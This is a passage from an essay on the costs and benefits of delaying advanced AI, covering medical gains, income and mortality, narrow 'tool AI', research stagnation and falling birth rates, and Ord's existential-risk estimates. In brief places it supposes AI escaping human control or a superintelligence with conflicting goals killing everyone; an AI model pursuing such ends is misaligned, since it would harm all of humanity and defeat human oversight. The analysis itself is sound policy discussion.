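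These four causes kill about 2.8 million people a year. Existing treatments would not have saved all of them, but the total is more than twice the yearly loss in the low case. If AI proves only modestly useful in medicine, delivering existing treatments to everyone could save more lives than bringing AI forward by a year.

Health care delivery is improving slowly. WHO's global score for access to essential health services rose from 68 to 71 between 2015 and 2023. A quarter of the world's population faced financial hardship because of health costs. Scientific American reported in 2026 that measles vaccination remains below the level that prevents outbreaks.

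Much of the problem is a lack of money. WHO estimates that spending an extra $3 per person per year on non-communicable diseases could prevent 12 million deaths by 2030, according to RTTNews' *WHO Warns Slowing Progress On Noncommunicable Diseases*. That is about $25 billion a year for 8.2 billion people. Governments learned this without superintelligence, and they could spend the money during a pause in AI development.

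Supporters of faster AI can reply that treatments do eventually spread. Measles deaths, for example, fell by 81% between 2000 and 2023. Better medicines might also be easier to deliver. Curing tuberculosis usually takes months of pills, and many patients stop early. A cure given as a single injection would require far less work from clinics. A vaccine that survives without refrigeration could reach villages without reliable electricity. If AI designed products like these, treatments would reach a larger share of people, and doctors could treat more diseases.

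### How much income would the world lose?

Economists disagree about AI and income even more than the three cases disagree about lives. Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy, and that businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14.4% on each, productivity would rise by

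0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66%

With extra investment included, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, would rise by about 1% to 1.6% over the decade.

Later forecasts from mainstream institutions are similar or somewhat higher. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) that AI would make US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The International Monetary Fund said in its *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026 that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth in the medium term. Over ten years, that would make the world about 1% to 8% richer than it would otherwise be.

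Other economists have modelled a much larger change. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) considers growth of 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Growth today depends partly on the number of workers, which nobody can increase quickly. If AI could do nearly all work, businesses could use their profits to build more computers and robots, whose work would bring in more profits to reinvest. Some of the AIs would also do research, making later machines more productive.

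Work that AI cannot speed up could stop this process early, because the slowest step limits an economy much as it limits drug development. If a tenth of essential work stayed at its present speed, output could never exceed ten times today's level, and growth of 30% a year would reach that ceiling in about nine years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed such objections in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They judged explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unjustified.

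These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different technologies. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton estimated the effects of AI that helps with some tasks, while Davidson considered AI that could do almost all of them. Most proposals for a pause target the second kind. Readers can therefore learn little from Acemoglu's figure about the cost of a pause that delayed AGI, or from Davidson's about the cost of restricting today's chatbots.

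The formula for lives also applies to a one-off rise in income. World output is about $110 trillion a year. If AI would eventually raise it by 1% to 1.6%, a year's delay would cost $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion in total, or roughly $130 to $215 per person, spread over the years in which the gain builds up.

Explosive growth would make the loss much larger. If growth jumped from 3% to 30% a year, a one-year delay would leave the world about 21% poorer in every later year of the boom. After ten years, output would be 11 times today's level instead of 14 times, a gap of nearly three times what the world now produces in a year. But people would already be far richer than they are now, and extra money matters less to the rich than to the poor.

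### How income affects mortality

Extra income saves the most lives where people are poorest. In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston showed that life expectancy rises steeply with income among poor countries and levels off among rich ones. A poor family can spend a little more money on food, clean water or a trip to a clinic, all of which a rich family can already afford.

*Wealthier is Healthier* (Pritchett and Summers, 1996) found that a 10% rise in a country's income eventually cuts child mortality by about 2% to 4%. In 2023, 4.67 million children under five died, so a permanent income gain of 1.6% would prevent about 15,000 to 30,000 deaths a year. If AI instead doubled incomes in poor countries, it would prevent between 600,000 and 1.1 million a year. By the D × A rule, delaying either gain by a year would eventually result in that many more child deaths.

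These estimates assume that poor countries share in the gains. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 55% of studies on income predicted mainly positive effects from AI, but 57% of studies on inequality predicted mainly negative ones. If most of the new income went to the owners of AI companies and data centres, world output could rise a great deal with little effect on child mortality.

Preston also found that rising income explained only about 10% to 25% of the gains in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the gains came from other changes, such as better medicine and public health, which helped countries at every level of income. AI might therefore save more lives through new treatments than by making people richer. The two effects overlap, because families and governments would spend some of their extra income on the treatments already counted in the three cases. Adding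 the two totals would count some lives twice.

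## Do the medical gains require superintelligence?

Many people who favour caution agree that AI could do a great deal for medicine, but deny that this requires superintelligence. They think researchers could find most of the cures with safer kinds of AI, more money and faster trials. If they are right, delaying superintelligence would forfeit only the remaining cures.

### A safer route to the cures

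Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein. A system that can only do this cannot make plans or act in the world, so it could hardly escape human control. Supporters of the safer route would build many more such tools and let people decide what to study and how to use the results.

Some of the largest time savings need no AI. In the earlier example of a ten-year drug programme, patients would still wait six years if the research were instant. If the research took as long as it does now but the trials were cut to one year, they would wait five. Good organisation can make some trials very fast. In 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial took about three months to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among severely ill COVID patients. Few other trials could be that quick, but governments could reduce the delays that paperwork and slow recruitment cause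 in many of them.

Governments could also deliver existing treatments more widely. Diarrhoea, tuberculosis, malaria and measles kill 2.8 million people a year, more than a quarter as many as advanced AI would eventually save in the middle case above.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues for the safer route in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its chapter "Engineering the future" argues that "Tool AI" under human control could provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". Aguirre responds to Amodei's hope for a datacenter full of geniuses by saying that the world already has millions of talented people whom AI tools could make more productive. He concedes that curing every disease would take longer this way, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because new medicines would be of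 little use if unstable AI led to a world war or the collapse of society.

Aguirre also argues that waiting is safer even if some benefits do require AGI, because people can build it once they know how to control it, and almost everyone will still enjoy those benefits. But almost everyone would benefit only if the wait were fairly short. At the present death rate, roughly one person in 13 would die within a decade, and most people now over 40 would not survive a wait of 50 years.

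### Choosing which technologies come first

The safer route is an example of differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought that governments and funders could influence the order in which technologies arrive, and that they should speed up those that reduce existential risk and slow down those that raise it. The order matters. A vaccine factory, for example, saves far more lives if it opens before a pandemic than a year after one begins.

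Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea, defensive acceleration (d/acc), in his essay *My techno-optimism*, published a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but wanted people to choose the direction of progress. Defensive acceleration favours technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. It would bring some medical benefits forward, mainly against infections. It would do less for patients with cancer or heart disease, which kill far more people than infections do in most years.

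Aguirre's plan would restrict AI according to its autonomy, generality and intelligence. It would allow systems that are strong in one of these or, with more care, in two. A protein predictor is highly capable but narrow. A self-driving car is capable and autonomous, but it can only drive. A chatbot that answers experts' questions is capable and general, but it does not act by itself. The plan would forbid AGI and superintelligence, which combine all three, until developers can guarantee that people will stay in control. The ban would cover Amodei's virtual biologist, which would plan and run whole research programmes.

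To enforce it, Aguirre would limit the computation that goes into any AI system, initially to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Biologists could still train large models under this limit. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a thousandth of the limit. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would also be liable for any harm those systems caused, even without proof of negligence. Aguirre renewed his call for purpose-built tools in the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*.

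### What narrow and general systems have done

Narrow AI has had its clearest success in predicting protein structures. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment could take months or years. In 2020, Google's DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 could predict many shapes about as accurately as experiments could. The company later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

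Narrow systems have also found possible drugs. James Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how well about 2,300 molecules stopped *E. coli* from growing and trained a system on the results. They then used it to search about 6,000 other compounds. In 2020 they reported that one of these, which they named halicin, cured mice of drug-resistant bacterial infections. Rentosertib, the lung drug now in phase III trials, came from AI that Insilico built specifically for drug discovery.

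General models have begun to do other parts of the work, such as reading papers, proposing hypotheses and deciding what to test. In 2025, FutureHouse described using Robin, a group of AI agents built on general language models, to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The agents suggested experiments and analysed the results, which pointed to ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. People did all the laboratory work. The tests were on cells, so they cannot show whether the drug helps patients. Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems also used a general model.

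The narrow systems have come closer to helping patients, partly because developers have used them for longer. Neither kind is superintelligent, so these results show that AI can help medicine without superintelligence, but not how many cures would require it.

### Could narrow tools defeat ageing?

AlphaFold's developers had unusual advantages: a precise question, a public archive of about 170,000 known protein structures to train on, and a regular contest in which organisers checked predictions against new experiments. Researchers who study ageing have nothing comparable. They disagree about what causes it and may need decades to learn whether a treatment lengthens human life. In a blog post on longevity research, Chinen (2026) notes that some proposed causes, such as damage to DNA, are very broad and may have deeper causes.

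A narrow tool cannot learn from data that nobody has collected. A more general system might work out which data to collect and how, which is the kind of help Amodei expects from a virtual biologist. But a superintelligence would also have to wait for the experiments. Chinen calls AI the "black sheep" of the field because its supporters have had no concrete path to longer lives beyond the belief that AI geniuses would find one. He mentions two approaches that do not require understanding ageing first. One is replacing worn-out organs, cells or other body parts, and the other is cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later.

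Keeping people in charge may also make AI much less useful to science. Scientists use a narrow tool to answer questions they choose, so progress still depends on how many scientists there are and how fast they work. Anthropic's enzyme search took less than a day, but might have taken weeks if a person had needed to approve every step. Tool AI can have some autonomy in a limited task like this, but the more research scientists delegate to a system, the closer it comes to what Aguirre would forbid.

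Restrictions on general AI could also slow narrow AI, because both use the same chips, methods and engineers. DeepMind developed AlphaFold with Google's money while pursuing AGI. A company that could not sell more powerful general models might have less to spend on biology. Aguirre instead expects that companies would move their resources into smaller, more specialised systems.

The effect on medical research probably depends on the type of restriction. A computing limit set at a thousand times what a large protein model needs would barely affect biologists directly. In a January 2025 essay, Buterin suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if milder rules proved too weak. A cut of that size would leave far less computing power for medical research unless governments exempted it.

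### What if a breakthrough comes first?

Bostrom's case for haste depends on how many people would die before superintelligence arrives, so treatments that kept them alive would weaken it. He accepts that effective anti-ageing therapies, whether from narrow AI or from research without AI, could push the best launch date back considerably. Even the prospect of such therapies could have this effect, because people who anticipated them would already expect to live longer.

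He gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. If deaths fell by the same proportion, the wait would include five years at the present death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it. That is as many deaths as

5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 years

at the present rate. With 62 million deaths a year, about 590 million people would die during the wait instead of 3.1 billion.

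Bostrom doubts that such a breakthrough will come quickly, because new treatments must pass long trials and then reach billions of people. If death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise, because nearly general AI could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. He finds a medical breakthrough more plausible if AGI is several decades away.

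He also models an extreme case, in which death rates fall as low as he expects superintelligence to make them, just as AGI becomes possible. The best pause gets longer, but not dramatically. One reason is that he expects safety research to progress fastest soon after AGI exists, so waiting longer adds little. He also discounts benefits by 3% for each year they are delayed. When he lowers this rate to 1.5%, the best pause becomes much longer in cases where the initial risk is very high. He thinks that even if nobody died, people might want superintelligence fairly soon because it could improve their lives.

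Readers of Bostrom's LessWrong post complained that he never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. One noted that he works through eight scenarios for progress in AI safety but gives no probability that biotechnology will greatly extend lives in the next 20 to 40 years. A defender pointed to the cases in which death rates fall, but the critic replied that these show what a breakthrough would change, not whether to expect one. Another reader thought Bostrom had settled the answer in advance by assuming that only AI could provide immortality.

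In the same discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for AI, but said that it had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up and saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, but he offered no numbers.

The complaint is fair, but a modest chance of a breakthrough would not change his results much. If the breakthrough in his 50-year example had a 30% chance of happening, expected deaths during the wait would fall by about a quarter, from 3.1 billion to about 2.35 billion.

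Alex P reports in *Alex P's Shortform* that many people in longevity circles expect AI to cure ageing and dismiss concerns about its safety. He thinks they would be less opposed to slowing AI down if they saw real progress against ageing by other means.

### How much would have to come without superintelligence?

For someone choosing between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, the safer route would have to provide nearly as much as superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 years after a successful launch, a gain of 1,360 years. If a share s of that gain were available anyway, the break-even risk would be

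(1 − s) × 1,360 ÷ 1,400, or about 97% × (1 − s)

If there were no safer route, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would refuse only if s were above about 79%, meaning other medicine would have to raise life expectancy to more than 1,120 years. Cures for cancer and heart disease would fall far short of that unless doctors could also stop ageing.

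A much smaller share can be enough to justify waiting, because a delay forfeits only the lives that superintelligence would have saved in the meantime. Suppose that a delay of D years lowers the catastrophe probability by r, that N people are alive, and that each year of delay costs A lives if there is no safer route. If the safer route would save a share s of those lives just as soon, the delay saves more lives than it costs when

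r × N > D × A × (1 − s)

The table gives the smallest share that would justify a ten-year delay for eight billion people. It uses the low, middle and high estimates of A from the previous section (1.3 million, 10.4 million and 42.9 million lives). "None" means the delay would be worthwhile without any help from the safer route.

| Fall in catastrophe probability over ten years | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
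|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 38% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.5 percentage points | None | 62% | 91% |
| 1 percentage point | None | 23% | 81% |
| 2 percentage points | None | None | 63% |
| 5 percentage points | None | None | 7% |

The third row shows Barnett's example of a delay he would reject, a decade for one percentage point. On the middle estimate, the delay would be worthwhile if narrow AI, faster trials and better health care could save 23% of the lives. On the high estimate, they would have to save 81%. Anyone who accepts the high estimate probably expects superintelligence to treat ageing itself, which narrow tools seem least able to do.

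## Does civilisation need AI to escape research stagnation and falling birth rates?

The estimates so far assume that medicine and the economy would keep improving at a fair pace without advanced AI. Some economists doubt this because they think each new idea takes more researchers to find than the last, and falling birth rates will eventually shrink the supply of researchers. If they are right, a world that refused advanced AI might end up in stagnation, a long period in which technology and incomes barely improve.

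### Are new ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity is growth per researcher. The number of researchers here is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so that money spent on equipment counts too.

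Computer chips are the clearest case of falling research productivity in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity in chips has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its old level. The paper also found declines in most of the other fields it examined.

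| Field | Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Crops | Yield per acre | About 5% | 14 years |
| New drugs | Number approved in the US | 3.5% | 20 years |
| US economy | Output from the same labour and equipment | 5.1% | 13 years |

For cancer, they compared the years of life saved by better survival with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial corresponded to more than eight years saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one by 2006. The figure had risen in the decade before the mid-1980s, so it has not fallen throughout.

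Critics mostly accept these numbers but dispute what they mean. Clancy's review *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, published by the OECD, found considerable agreement about the data despite the intense debate. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* challenges the expectation that a fixed number of researchers should produce a constant percentage gain. Suppose a team of plant breeders adds two bushels an acre to wheat yields every year. That is a 2% gain when the yield is 100 bushels and a 1% gain when it is 200. Bloom and colleagues would say the team's productivity had halved, although it adds as much wheat as before. The objection is reasonable, but the worry about growth remains because yields would still rise by a smaller percentage each year.

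Teresa Fort and colleagues pose a more serious challenge in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They tracked American firms' patents over 46 years and found that the number of patents per researcher rose. The link between patents and firms' growth was fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patents declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms can file more without inventing more. But if the paper is right, something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back, and millions of AI researchers might do less for the economy than Bloom's figures suggest.

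### Why growth may depend on having more and more researchers

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had already developed a theory of growth when ideas become harder to find, known as semi-endogenous growth theory. It explains the research that drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the basic version takes as given.

Let A be the level of productivity and N the number of researchers. In a simple version,

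growth rate of A = c × N ÷ A^β

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' results imply that β is about 3, so each 1% rise in productivity makes the next 1% rise about 3% harder to achieve. For growth to stay constant, N must rise as fast as A³, which means growing three times as fast as A. Therefore

long-run growth rate = growth rate of the number of researchers ÷ 3

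If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, productivity and income per person can grow by 1% a year indefinitely. If the number stays constant, income still rises, but more and more slowly. The table starts from growth of 1% a year and sets today's income per person at 1.

| Number of researchers | Income after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
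| Grows 3% a year | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 | No limit |
| Stays constant | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.91 | No limit, but ever slower |
| Falls 1% a year | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.59 |

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) studied the case in the last row. In his model everyone has some chance of producing an idea, so the flow of ideas shrinks with the population. When the population falls by 1% a year, income per person ends up 60% to 90% higher than today and then stops rising. The higher figure assumes a lower β and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Even in an older type of model, where ideas do not become harder to find, income stops rising at about 2.7 times its present level. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

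Jones doubts that having more land and machinery for each person would make a smaller population much richer. Populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year at most, whereas machines and buildings wear out at 3% to 5% a year or more, so people would not accumulate a growing surplus of them. Kuruc (2026), in *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, similarly finds little evidence that freeing natural resources would raise living standards much. A smaller economy would also have to spend a larger share of its income on projects with large fixed costs, such as carbon capture.

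Ideas are different because any number of people can use the same one. A vaccine recipe works as well for ten billion people as for one billion, but a population of ten billion is more likely to include someone who discovers it.

### When will the population start to fall?

The UN (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in its projections a decade earlier.

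Women had an average of 2.3 children in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. In more than half of all countries the average was below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population constant in the long run. Populations can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below that level. The demographer Frank Swiaczny explains in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* that this is because large generations born earlier are still reaching childbearing age and people are living longer.

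Some researchers think the UN's dates are too late. In August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued that humanity was probably already below replacement fertility. They found country-specific downward trends in 219 of 236 countries, none of them levelling off, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). If present trends continue, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, nearly three decades before the UN's date. The fall in fertility has been concentrated in poor and middle-income countries. Thailand's fertility was 0.87 children per woman in 2025 and Colombia's was 1.01, according to the Russian news site PLN-Pskov's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*.

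That would differ sharply from other projections. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, expects 9.6 billion people by 2050, according to BAQ.KZ's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?* The difference depends largely on whether fertility stabilises in countries where it is still falling. Jones says his own results are "not a forecast", and demographers' record with long-range projections justifies that caution.

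### AI as a new supply of researchers

If AI systems could do research, N would include them as well as people. Companies can build computers much faster than families can raise children. If β is 3 and the number of human researchers stays constant, the total research workforce would have to double about every 23 years to keep income growing by 1% a year. AI could supply all of those additional researchers, and Jones names it as one way the world might avoid the Empty Planet.

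A sudden increase in AI researchers could do much more. If it made the research workforce ten times as large, ten years of research would achieve as much as a century with the original workforce. Amodei's compressed 21st century is also a tenfold speedup, though he arrives at that figure differently. Duplicated work would reduce the gain. On Jones's alternative figures, a tenfold increase in researchers makes research about 5.6 times as fast, so a century of progress takes about 18 years. Slow experiments would reduce the gain further.

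A single increase in the number of AIs would also raise growth only temporarily. In the simple version, growth would jump from 1% to 10% a year, but if the number of AIs then stayed constant, it would fall to 2.5% within ten years. Forecasts of explosive growth, such as Davidson's, assume that the AI workforce keeps expanding.

Fernández-Villaverde links the two subjects in a lecture that Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, quotes: "Only two things are important right now in life: fertility and deep learning". (Deep learning is the method behind most modern AI.)

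Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in OpenAI, reached a similar view. According to The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, he has argued publicly since 2011 that technological progress slowed in the 1970s. He thinks computers and the internet improved a great deal but most other technologies disappointed. New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) discusses a New York Times interview from the same year, in which Thiel told Douthat that people should keep trying to build AI because the alternative was total stagnation.

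Thiel's reasons are partly political and religious. *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that explains his views without endorsing them, says he expects the Antichrist to promise peace and safety while creating a stagnant world state. He regards AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. In secular terms, he fears that people frightened by dangerous technologies will accept a global authority that halts progress.

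Yet Thiel is much less confident than Amodei about what AI will achieve. In the New York Times interview he compared it to the internet in the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps one percentage point a year to growth for 10 or 15 years. He was unsure that AI would be enough to end the stagnation. He also doubted that a lack of intelligence was the main obstacle, since societies already have clever people whose unconventional ideas they discourage. If he is right, adding AI researchers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

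The philosopher William MacAskill worries about stagnation because it could prolong a dangerous period. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he describes a civilisation that can engineer deadly viruses but has not yet developed good defences against them. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay still and will be safe only at the top.

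A small yearly danger becomes large if it continues for long enough. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% a year, the total risk would be about 1% over a decade, 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. MacAskill's argument assumes that further progress would reduce the danger, but it may not, because the same research might produce new weapons as well as defences.

MacAskill discusses automating research with AI as one way out of stagnation, but he does not conclude that faster is always better. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI might compress a century of technological change into a decade, leaving institutions too little time to deal with the dangers.

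### Other ways to keep research going

Many people who could do research never get the chance. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones asking how many talented researchers the world missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. UNESCO counted nearly 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, or about 0.12% of the world's population. In South Korea the share was about 0.8%. If every country reached South Korea's level, the world would have nearly seven times as many researchers, enough for their number to grow by 3% a year for more than 60 years even with no population growth.

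The new researchers would need good schools, laboratories and salaries, and some might be less productive than current ones. But this remedy needs no new technology, and China has already expanded its research workforce enormously.

Better institutions could also get more from existing researchers. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* describes a decline in breakthroughs but argues that it can be reversed. Cutting paperwork is an obvious step. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, American scientists with federal grants said that administrative work took up about 44% of their research time. Halving that would give them 39% more time for research, equivalent to 11 years of 3% annual growth in their number. Like recruiting more researchers, this is a gain a country can make only once.

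Higher fertility would address the problem directly, but governments have had little success in raising it. South Korea spent more than $200 billion on encouraging births from 2006 onwards, and its fertility still fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that modern life itself is the cause, because it makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have no children at all. Even a successful policy would work slowly, since a child born today is unlikely to produce research for 25 years.

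Jones finds that societies have a long time to act. In his model, policies that raise births can restore lasting growth in population and income if governments adopt them before productivity growth falls to about 0.1% a year. After that, even the best policy leads to stagnation. In the last row of the income table, growth would take nearly 120 years to fall that low, although the row assumes the number of researchers starts shrinking at once.

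He also mentions that medicine could reduce mortality enough for populations to grow despite low fertility. Treatments for ageing would therefore help research as well as patients, whether or not superintelligence produced them.

### Is stagnation a reason to hurry?

Someone could accept that civilisation will eventually need AI researchers and still see no reason to rush. The UN projects that world population will peak in about 60 years, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project a peak in about 30. A ten-year pause beginning now would end well before either date.

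The number of young adults will peak before the total population does, because births fall first. According to For Our Posterity, Jones attributes about 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly American growth since the 1950s to temporary causes, including longer schooling and a rising share of people who do research. Neither can rise forever, so economic growth could slow while the population is still increasing.

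Even so, the slowdown would do little harm within ten years. In the income model, people become 10.5% richer over a decade if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, 9.1% richer if it stays constant, and 8.7% richer if it falls by 1% a year. After 200 years, people would be nearly five times as rich if the number of researchers kept growing as they would be if it kept falling. Stagnation is therefore a strong argument against giving up advanced AI forever, but a much weaker one against waiting ten years for it.

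Thiel's supporters could reply that a pause might never end, because an authority powerful enough to enforce it worldwide would be reluctant to give up its power. But this political argument would apply just as well if birth rates were rising.

Slower research would somewhat increase the deaths caused by delaying AI. The middle case in the earlier estimates assumed that ordinary research would fail to save 75% of the lives AI could save. If stagnation raised that share to 90%, each year of delay would lead to 12.5 million deaths instead of 10.4 million. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, a ten-year delay would then have to cut the probability of catastrophe by about 1.6 percentage points, instead of 1.3, to save more lives than it lost.

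## Would advanced AI lower the other risks of human extinction?

Any delay in building advanced AI carries a smaller version of the danger MacAskill sees in a long stagnation. During the delay, civilisation could be destroyed by a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI might have helped to prevent. Unlike the medical argument, this one appeals to people who care mainly about future generations, because a pandemic that killed everyone would prevent those generations from existing, just as an AI catastrophe would.

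State risk builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, while transition risk comes from making a change and is faced only once. For example, a family living below an unstable slope might have a 1% chance each year of being killed by a landslide. The only road out is icy, and driving it today carries a 3% chance of death. If repairs will cut the driving risk to 1% within a year, the family should wait, because their total risk will be about 2%. If repairs will cut it only to 2.5%, waiting brings the total to about 3.5%, so they should leave now.

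Nuclear war is a state risk for humanity, and launching superintelligence is a transition risk. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with suitable goals could advise governments on the consequences of major decisions, help them avoid war and counter new biological weapons. It would probably help more against biological weapons than against nuclear war. Designing a vaccine is largely a scientific problem, so more intelligence should speed it up. Nuclear disarmament has stalled mainly because governments do not trust one another, and better advice might not change that.

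### What Ord's estimates imply

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates of these risks in *The Precipice* (2020). They are his personal judgements of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Existential catastrophes include permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. The figures below come from MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* and, for pandemics, from the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

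| Source of danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 2.0% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| **Sum without AI** | | **about 9%** |
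| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | 10% |

Spread evenly over a century, 9% is about 0.09 percentage points a year. (The sum and the division are not Ord's.) If superintelligence would end all of these dangers, then considering only these risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts AI risk by more than 0.09 points, which is less than a hundredth of Ord's 10% estimate for AI. If superintelligence would remove only half of the other risk, the delay would need to cut AI risk by about 0.045 points.

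If the background risk were ten times higher, a year's delay would have to cut AI risk by 0.9 percentage points, or nearly a tenth of Ord's figure. But a yearly risk of 0.9% would mean about a 60% chance of catastrophe within a century even without AI, far more than Ord estimates.

Ordinary deaths also increase the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay. The middle case above had 10.4 million deaths per year of delay, or 0.13% of the eight billion people now alive. Someone who counts both losses would want a year's delay to cut AI risk by at least about 0.22 percentage points.

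More than half of the 9% comes from Ord's two vaguest categories, "unforeseen" and "other" risks. The "other" risks include nanotechnology, dystopias, radical scientific experiments and aliens. A superintelligence might protect people from some of these, but it could also make a dystopia easier to maintain. Without these two categories, the sum falls to 3.6% a century, or 0.036 percentage points a year.

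Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA suspects that even this range is too narrow. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the results of a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%. These totals include extinction caused by AI, but even if none of it came from AI, the background risk would be only about 0.013 percentage points a year for the superforecasters and 0.08 for the experts. If the superforecasters' figure is right, the other risks of extinction give almost no reason to accelerate AI.

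The 9% figure may also be too low, because Ord's estimates allow for people responding to these dangers, perhaps with help from AI. A world that refused advanced AI might therefore face more risk than he expects.

Ord reviewed the risks again in a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but gave no new figures. He thought nuclear risk had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. He expected a new arms race, and the MacArthur Foundation had withdrawn from work to reduce nuclear risk, after supplying about 45% of its funding. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer following the worst path and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. Covid exposed serious weaknesses in public health institutions, but vaccines arrived sooner than experts had expected.

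These changes barely affect the calculation. If the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war had risen tenfold, to 1%, the sum would go from about 9% to about 10%. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics matters far more, and he thinks AI could raise that risk.

### Binder's model of when to launch

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, compares state risk with transition risk over time. It assumes that a safe superintelligence would protect humanity for good and that an unsafe one would kill everyone. The only aim is to maximise humanity's chance of reaching the safe outcome, so ordinary deaths in the meantime do not count.

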